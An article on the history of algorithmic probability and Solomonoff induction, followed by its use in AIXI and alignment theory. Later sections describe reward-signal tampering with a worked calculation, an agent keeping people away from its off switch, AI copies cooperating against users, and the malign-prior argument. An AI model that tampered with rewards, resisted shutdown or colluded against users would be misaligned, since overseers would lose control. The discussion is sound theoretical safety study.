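where $r_i$ is the $i$-th semimeasure on the list. The weights add up to about 0.82, so the total probability stays below 1. Since no term of the sum is negative, $m(x)$ is at least $r_i(x)/2i^2$ for every $i$. If the true probabilities happen to be the tenth entry on the list, $m$ gives every object at least 1/200 of its true probability. In this sense $m$ is the largest member of the class.

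Levin notes that ordinary analysis has no such largest member. For any convergent series of positive terms, another convergent series has terms that become larger than those of the first by an ever-growing factor. A largest member exists here only because the class is limited to what algorithms can approximate.

The same construction applied to sequences yields, up to a constant factor, the quantity $M$ that a universal monotone machine produces from coin tosses. Vitanyi (2010), in *Ray Solomonoff, Founding Father of Algorithmic Information Theory*, credits Levin with making Solomonoff's version of the machine mathematically sound. Solomonoff welcomed the new formalism, except for its probabilities adding up to less than 1.

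Levin's work also improved the definition of complexity. By the coding theorem, the negative logarithm of $m(x)$ is the complexity of $x$ on a prefix machine, up to a constant. Levin considers this a more satisfactory measure than the one Kolmogorov proposed in 1965, and he used it to give better definitions of randomness in 1973 and of information in 1974. Li and Vitanyi note that Chaitin arrived at the prefix version independently in 1975.

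According to Gács and Vitányi, Levin introduced the universal semimeasure as a natural framework for studying complexity and randomness, not to repair Solomonoff's theory. Levin added a reference to Solomonoff's work after Kolmogorov told him about it, but he had "a hard time digesting the informalities" and appreciated the ideas only later.

### Why Kolmogorov's name stuck

In 1988, Li and Vitanyi listed seven names for the theory, among them "Kolmogorov-Chaitin randomness", "descriptive complexity" and "program-size complexity". They thought "Solomonoff-Kolmogorov-Chaitin complexity" would be the most appropriate, but used "Kolmogorov complexity" because it was well entrenched. By the following year, they wrote only that there was "a case to be made" for the longer name.

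One reason for the entrenchment is Kolmogorov's fame. *Andrei Nikolaevich Kolmogorov* (Kendall, Batchelor and colleagues, 1990) recounts that he became an international celebrity at 19, when he constructed a function whose Fourier series diverges almost everywhere. In 1968 the sociologist Robert Merton coined the term "Matthew effect" for the tendency of credit to go to already eminent scientists, after a verse in the Gospel of Matthew about giving more to those who have.

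The other reason that Semenov and colleagues give is the clarity of Kolmogorov's papers. Solomonoff wrote in 1964 that he felt one of his main equations was "likely to be correct or almost correct", and Semenov and colleagues remark that it is easy to imagine how mathematicians reacted. Kolmogorov's papers were clearer, but the difference is easy to exaggerate. In *Inspiring, Enigmatic, Incomplete*, DeDeo applies all three adjectives to Kolmogorov's 1965 paper, which he considers one of the most misread in its field. Its remarks on randomness are a sketch. But mathematicians could use its definition and theorem as they stood, whereas they first had to find them in Solomonoff's papers.

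Solomonoff also had no university post and so no students to carry on his work. His employer failed in 1968, when the US government stopped paying for civilian research out of the defence budget, and two years later he founded a one-man company. Kolmogorov had followers who extended his theory. Martin-Löf worked in Moscow in 1964–1965 and lectured on the subject in Erlangen in 1966, and Levin made some of the most important later discoveries. V'yugin writes that Levin himself could not supervise students, and that the KGB and the Communist Party kept him out of graduate school despite Kolmogorov's support.

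These explanations are difficult to separate, because Kolmogorov had the fame, the clear proofs and the students. The best evidence for fame is that Solomonoff's papers apparently received little attention until Kolmogorov began to cite them, according to Gács and Vitányi, even though they had been in print for four years and Minsky had publicised the main result in 1961. Kolmogorov's citations did not make the papers clearer, so readers must have come because of his standing or because his own papers had made them curious about the subject. His fame therefore kept Solomonoff's name off the theory but also brought Solomonoff readers.

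Kolmogorov's fame can bring him credit even for work he did not do. An online forum post about his 1970 address to the International Congress of Mathematicians is titled *Kolmogorov's theory of algorithmic probability*. Specialists are more careful. Li and Vitanyi call the universal prior the "Solomonoff-Levin distribution" and keep Kolmogorov's name for complexity. This division reflects what each man cared about most and credits Levin, but it obscures that Solomonoff had both ideas first. Vitanyi later raised the possibility of the name "Solomonoff complexity" but kept the established one.

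In 2003 the Computer Learning Research Centre at Royal Holloway, University of London, chose Solomonoff as the first recipient of its Kolmogorov Award, and he gave the first Kolmogorov Lecture.

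## Solomonoff induction in AIXI and alignment theory

Solomonoff's method predicts how a sequence continues by comparing two algorithmic probabilities. If the sequence so far is $x$, the probability that $y$ comes next is

$$M(y \mid x) = \frac{M(xy)}{M(x)}$$

where $xy$ means $x$ followed by $y$. The denominator is the total weight of the programs whose output begins with $x$, and the numerator is the weight of those that go on to print $y$. Programs drop out when they print a wrong symbol, and the rest keep their relative weights. This is Bayes's rule applied to the universal prior, and researchers call it Solomonoff induction.

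In 2000 the computer scientist Marcus Hutter extended Solomonoff induction from predicting to acting. His idealised agent, AIXI, has since become a test case in alignment theory, the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend. Because AIXI has unlimited computing power, its failures must come from its goal, its prior or its place in the world.

### How accurate the predictions are

In 1978 Solomonoff proved that his predictions are accurate in the long run if the sequence comes from a computable source. A source $\mu$ is any rule that gives the probability of each next symbol, such as a deterministic program or a biased coin. Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, gives the theorem for binary sequences, up to an additive constant, as

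$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} \mathbf{E}\left[\big(M(1 \mid x_{<t}) - \mu(1 \mid x_{<t})\big)^2\right] \le \frac{\ln 2}{2}\, K(\mu)$$

Here $x_{<t}$ is the sequence before step $t$, $\mathbf{E}$ is the average over the sequences the source might produce, and $K(\mu)$ is the length of the shortest program that computes the source's probabilities. The error is the gap between the predictor's probability and the source's, so a perfect prediction for a coin that lands heads 70 percent of the time is a probability of 0.7 for heads.

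If $K(\mu)$ is 100 bits, and we ignore the additive constant, the total expected squared error is at most about 34.7, however long the sequence. At most 3,465 predictions can have an expected squared error of 0.01 or more, so in a sequence of a million predictions, more than 99.6 percent have an expected squared error below 0.01.

The proof is short for a deterministic source. Let $a_t$ be the probability that the predictor gives to the correct symbol at step $t$. The squared error $(1-a_t)^2$ is at most $-\frac{1}{2}\ln a_t$. The sum of the logarithms $\ln a_t$ is the logarithm of the product of the $a_t$, and this product is at least the probability that $M$ gives to the whole sequence. That probability is at least $2^{-K}$, because the shortest program alone contributes that much. The total squared error is therefore at most $\frac{\ln 2}{2}K$.

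The theorem also makes predictions machine-independent in a way Solomonoff's early papers did not. Changing to a machine that needs a 500-bit prefix adds at most 500 bits to $K(\mu)$, which raises the limit on total error by about 173.

The theorem bounds the total error but not when the errors occur. Solomonoff (2003), in *Three Kinds of Probabilistic Induction*, imagines asking a system about algebra until its errors are small and then switching to linguistics. The errors would jump, which is consistent with the theorem because a source covering both subjects has a longer description than one covering only algebra. He also concludes that errors in individual bits must shrink faster than $1/n$, where $n$ is the length of the sequence, but a finite total guarantees this only for most values of $n$. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, show that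 after a run of $n$ ones, the probability of a zero is roughly $2^{-K(n)}$. This probability is higher after 1,000,000 ones than after 982,093 because 1,000,000 has a shorter description. Both probabilities are tiny, but the error can rise again late in a sequence.

### From prediction to action

In each cycle $k$, from 1 to $m$, the AIXI agent performs an action $a_k$, and the environment returns an observation $o_k$ and a reward $r_k$. In chess, the reward might be 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 otherwise. Hutter treats each possible environment as a program $q$ that turns actions into observations and rewards, and gives it the weight $2^{-\ell(q)}$, where $\ell(q)$ is the program's length in bits.

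The agent discards every program that fails to reproduce what it has seen so far. For each plan of action, it then works out the total future reward in each remaining environment and averages the results by weight. A plan can depend on later observations, so the calculation alternates between choosing the best action and averaging over what might follow. Finally, the agent performs the first action of the best plan. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, writes all of this in one line:

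$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{o_k r_k}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{o_m r_m}\,[r_k+\cdots+r_m]\sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_1\ldots a_m)\,=\,o_1r_1\ldots o_mr_m} 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

The last sum runs over all programs that fit the history, as in Solomonoff's prediction formula, so the agent may choose differently than if it used only the shortest one. Suppose five programs remain. In the shortest, which is 10 bits long, the left button gives a reward of 1 and the right button gives 0. In the other four, each 11 bits long, the rewards are reversed. An agent that used only the shortest program would press left. But the four longer programs have a combined weight of $4 \times 2^{-11} = 2^{-9}$, twice that of the shortest, so AIXI expects a reward of 2/3 from the right button and 1/3 from the left.

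AIXI's choices therefore depend on algorithmic probability, and complexity matters mainly in theorems about how fast the agent learns. Among the sources of the theory, Hutter credits Solomonoff with the prior and Kolmogorov with the measure of simplicity. Rathmanner and Hutter go further and say that Solomonoff founded algorithmic information theory.

### Bad choices of machine

In *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*, his first report on AIXI, Hutter claimed to have strong arguments that it was "the most intelligent unbiased agent possible". The word "unbiased" was the weak point, because Leike and Hutter (2015) proved in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that an unlucky or malicious choice of universal machine can make AIXI follow almost any policy, however poor.

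Their main construction starts with an arbitrary computable policy, such as doing nothing. They add an environment that behaves exactly like the ordinary universal mixture as long as the agent follows this policy, but gives zero reward forever once it deviates. They then choose a machine that gives this environment a high weight. With rewards between 0 and 1 and a threshold of 0.01, the punishing environment has about 99 percent of the weight. Deviating is then worth less than 0.01 to the agent, so it follows the policy as long as it expects more than that from doing so.

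Experience does not correct the belief, because the punishing environment makes the same predictions as the ordinary mixture while the agent obeys. In a task that gives a reward of 1 for each correctly predicted bit, such a prior can keep AIXI following a policy that gets only every third bit right, which is worse than random guessing.

The invariance theorem still holds here, with a small constant. By Leike and Hutter's figures, at a threshold of 0.01 the bad machine needs a prefix of only seven bits to run the original machine's programs. For a passive predictor, seven bits would raise the limit on total error by about 2.4. Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, gives the usual reply to worries about the choice of machine, that different Solomonoff priors converge as data accumulate. That reply works for a predictor, which sees the next symbol whatever it predicted, but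 an agent sees only the results of the actions it takes. AIXI's predictions about its own policy do become accurate, but it is mistaken about actions it never tries.

To restrict the choice to natural machines, Leike and Hutter consider requiring short prefixes in both directions between the chosen machine and a reference machine, but someone would then have to choose the reference machine. The requirement would also give less protection against simple policies than against elaborate ones, since "do nothing" takes few bits to specify. Extra exploration is a better remedy. The agent BayesExp explores enough to approach the best achievable reward on average, whatever the machine. But it must take actions that it considers very likely to be harmful or dangerous, and it can meet this reward criterion by entering a trap where no action earns much.

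### Seizing the reward signal

Even with a good universal machine, AIXI's goal may cause trouble. The formula adds up the numbers that arrive on the reward channel, regardless of why they arrive. Suppose a trainer gives a reward of 1 for each completed task. The history fits both environments in which completing tasks causes reward and environments in which a signal on a wire causes it. If AIXI finds a way to control the signal, doing so would increase its reward in the second kind of environment.

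Hutter himself raised the problem in 2003. He wrote that sufficiently intelligent agents might manipulate or threaten their human teachers to get more reward, and that AIXI might "directly hack into its reward feedback". He argued that the first danger is not specific to AIXI, because any intelligence superior to humans could manipulate them. He thought hacking was unlikely to help the agent survive, and that AIXI would probably resist it as most people resist hard drugs.

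The comparison with drugs holds only if seizing the reward signal is likely to be fatal. Suppose an agent earns 0.5 per cycle by working and has a million cycles left. If it seizes the signal, it has a 40 percent chance of immediate shutdown and otherwise receives 1 in every cycle. Its expected total reward is 500,000 from working and 600,000 from seizing the signal. An agent that could also protect its power supply and keep people away from the off switch would have even more reason to seize it. Hutter's reply is therefore good evidence that an agent would avoid reckless tampering, but not that it would avoid careful tampering.

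He also points out that a robot may work perfectly until its battery is nearly empty and then stop, too late to learn from the experience. He therefore thinks a robot needs some built-in ability to survive. The same difficulty weakens his reply about drugs, because an agent cannot learn from its own death that tampering is fatal and would have to infer this from other evidence.

### An agent outside its world

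AIXI is poorly suited to reason about its own destruction because it is not part of the world it models. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, compare it to a video game player who watches the screen and presses buttons without believing that the game is simulating the player. AIXI's environments receive its actions from outside, and nothing that happens in them can rewrite its policy. A real AI system, however, runs on hardware that the world can damage or modify. Work on embedded agency addresses this difference by studying agents that are part of the world they reason about.

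The separation between AIXI and its environment is hard to remove because AIXI is incomputable. AIXI considers only environments whose probabilities an algorithm can approximate from below, and its own choices are harder to compute than that, so its hypotheses don't include a world that contains AIXI. The same problem arises when two AIXIs play against each other. Neither has the true environment among its hypotheses, so the usual learning guarantees don't apply.

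Hutter first dealt with incomputability by treating AIXI as an ideal to approximate. His AIXI*tl* does at least as well as any agent whose program has at most $l$ bits and takes at most $t$ steps per cycle, provided that the agent can prove how much reward to expect. AIXI*tl* needs about $t \cdot 2^l$ steps per cycle, and for programs of 100 bits $2^l$ is about $10^{30}$. Hutter reported in 2012 that a much rougher approximation had learned to play tic-tac-toe, Pac-Man and a simple form of poker by trial and error. But making the agent computable does not by itself make it part of the environment it models.

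The most direct way to do that is to apply the universal prior to actions and observations together, as if one program had produced both. Wyeth and Hutter examined this variant, which they call joint AIXI, because researchers had usually assumed, without proof, that it fails. They considered an environment that repeats each action back to the agent. A theorem in the 2011 paper *Universal Prediction of Selected Bits* implies that an adversary can choose the actions so that the predictor never learns this rule. Solomonoff's theorem does not apply because such a sequence of actions has no computable source. The predictor does learn every deterministic environment if its probabilities are rescaled to add up to 1, as Solomonoff preferred. It is unknown whether joint AIXI would choose such actions itself, so the result shows a gap in the guarantees but does not show that the agent behaves badly.

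Reflective oracles are a more successful approach. A reflective oracle is a hypothetical device that answers questions about the output probabilities of programs that can consult the same device, and it avoids paradoxes by sometimes answering at random. An AIXI that uses one is no harder to compute than the environments it considers, so it can include itself and others like it among its hypotheses. Wyeth and Hutter think this approach may be underappreciated, partly because an algorithm can approximate one such oracle in the limit. The approach's serious limitation is that the agent still has unlimited computing power, so it is unclear how the theory would apply to an agent that improves itself.

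In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) use reflective oracles to build agents that predict their own actions as well as their observations. Each hypothesis describes a whole universe that includes the agent. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players gains by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. When such an agent plays against an exact copy of itself, it treats its own choice as evidence of the copy's choice, so it can cooperate.

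Solomonoff's prior supports such reasoning. If two unrelated agents take 1,000 bits each to describe, describing both takes 2,000 bits, while describing two copies of one agent takes 1,000 bits plus a short instruction to copy. If that instruction takes 50 bits, a universe with the two copies starts with $2^{950}$ times the weight of a universe with the unrelated agents, other things being equal. Meulemans and colleagues prove that under this prior an agent's policy always carries some information about its environment.

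These results narrow one objection to AIXI. Hutter's original definition places the agent outside the world, but an agent with a Solomonoff prior need not be outside it. The new agents still maximise reward, so the problem of the reward signal remains. AI systems built from the same base model could also use the same reasoning to cooperate with one another against their users' wishes.

### Whether the universal prior is malign

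In 2016 the alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued that the universal prior might be "malign", meaning that some of its weight may belong to programs that contain people, or other intelligent beings, who try to influence whoever uses it. Mark Xu's *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (2020) is the best-known exposition. Xu says that little of the content is original and that he mainly fleshed out the arguments and constructed examples. The argument has five premises:

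1. The prior counts a program's length and ignores its running time. A short program can therefore simulate a whole universe for billions of years.
2. Some of these universes produce intelligent beings with enormous computing power.
3. Some of the beings want to influence other worlds, and work out that someone there may base important decisions on the universal prior.
4. They can control their program's output. They print the sequence that the user is observing, so that their program keeps its weight, and at a moment of their choice they print something false.
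5. The combined weight of such programs is at least comparable to that of the program that describes the user's data honestly.

The fifth premise, which sounds the least plausible, depends on how many bits each kind of program needs. Simulating a universe seems a roundabout way to produce a sequence, but an honest program also has to specify a universe, and then the place in it where the user's data appear. Suppose, using invented numbers because nobody knows the real ones, that the honest program needs 300 bits for the laws of physics and 200 for the place. A program containing simulated beings also needs 300 bits for their laws, but the beings may be able to write their output somewhere that takes only 50 bits to specify. If they divide their efforts equally among $2^{100}$ possible users, the programs aimed at each user have a combined weight of $2^{-450}$, against $2^{-500}$ for the honest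 program.

Solomonoff's theorem limits the damage, though it does not rule the argument out. With these numbers, the simulators have $2^{50}$ times the weight of the honest program just before their first false symbol. Each program that prints a false symbol is then eliminated. By the same multiplication of probabilities as in the proof above, the simulators can use up their advantage on one false prediction made with near certainty, or on about fifty in which they give the true symbol a probability of one half. They may wait until the millionth symbol to do it. This hardly matters to someone who makes many small decisions, but one false prediction could do serious damage if the user relies on it for an irreversible decision.

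The choice of machine matters here too. Solomonoff recommended building prior knowledge into the machine by giving useful concepts short definitions. If this cut 100 bits from the honest program and nothing from the simulators' program, the honest program would outweigh theirs by a factor of $2^{50}$. The reply is less convincing if the same definitions also shorten the simulators' program, as they might if the simulators share the user's physics.

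Incomputability creates another difficulty for the argument. If the user has access to the universal prior itself, no program can simulate the user's world exactly, so the simulators may not be able to print the right sequence for long enough. If the user has only a computable approximation, it may lack the resources to run the simulators' universe, and the simulators would then have no influence. To avoid this, the argument would have to assume that the approximation can reason about what the simulators would do without running them. A prediction method that penalised long running times would also reduce the simulators' weight.

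Critics disagree about whether the argument fails or just matters less than it seems. The blogger nostalgebraist writes in *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument* that the argument "never made sense to me". Charlie Steiner accepts that the prior is malign in the title of a 2022 post, listed in the LessWrong forum's index *Malign Prior Arguments*, but adds, "It's not a big deal." David Matolcsi, also in a title, calls the argument a special case of a simpler one. A similar worry can be raised without Solomonoff's prior, because anyone who thinks they may be living in a simulation has reason to ask what the simulators want.

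Cole Wyeth came to take the argument more seriously because of the problem of embedded agency. In *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (2025), he observes that Solomonoff induction "does not expect to be 'running on a computer'", although anything that makes predictions about our universe is part of that universe. He thinks this mistake in the prior may give simulators a way to influence its predictions, but he still has many reservations about the argument. Including the agent in its own hypotheses would not obviously prevent this influence. Meulemans and colleagues consider a class of universes that includes all computable ones, and their prior also favours universes with short descriptions, regardless of who lives in them.
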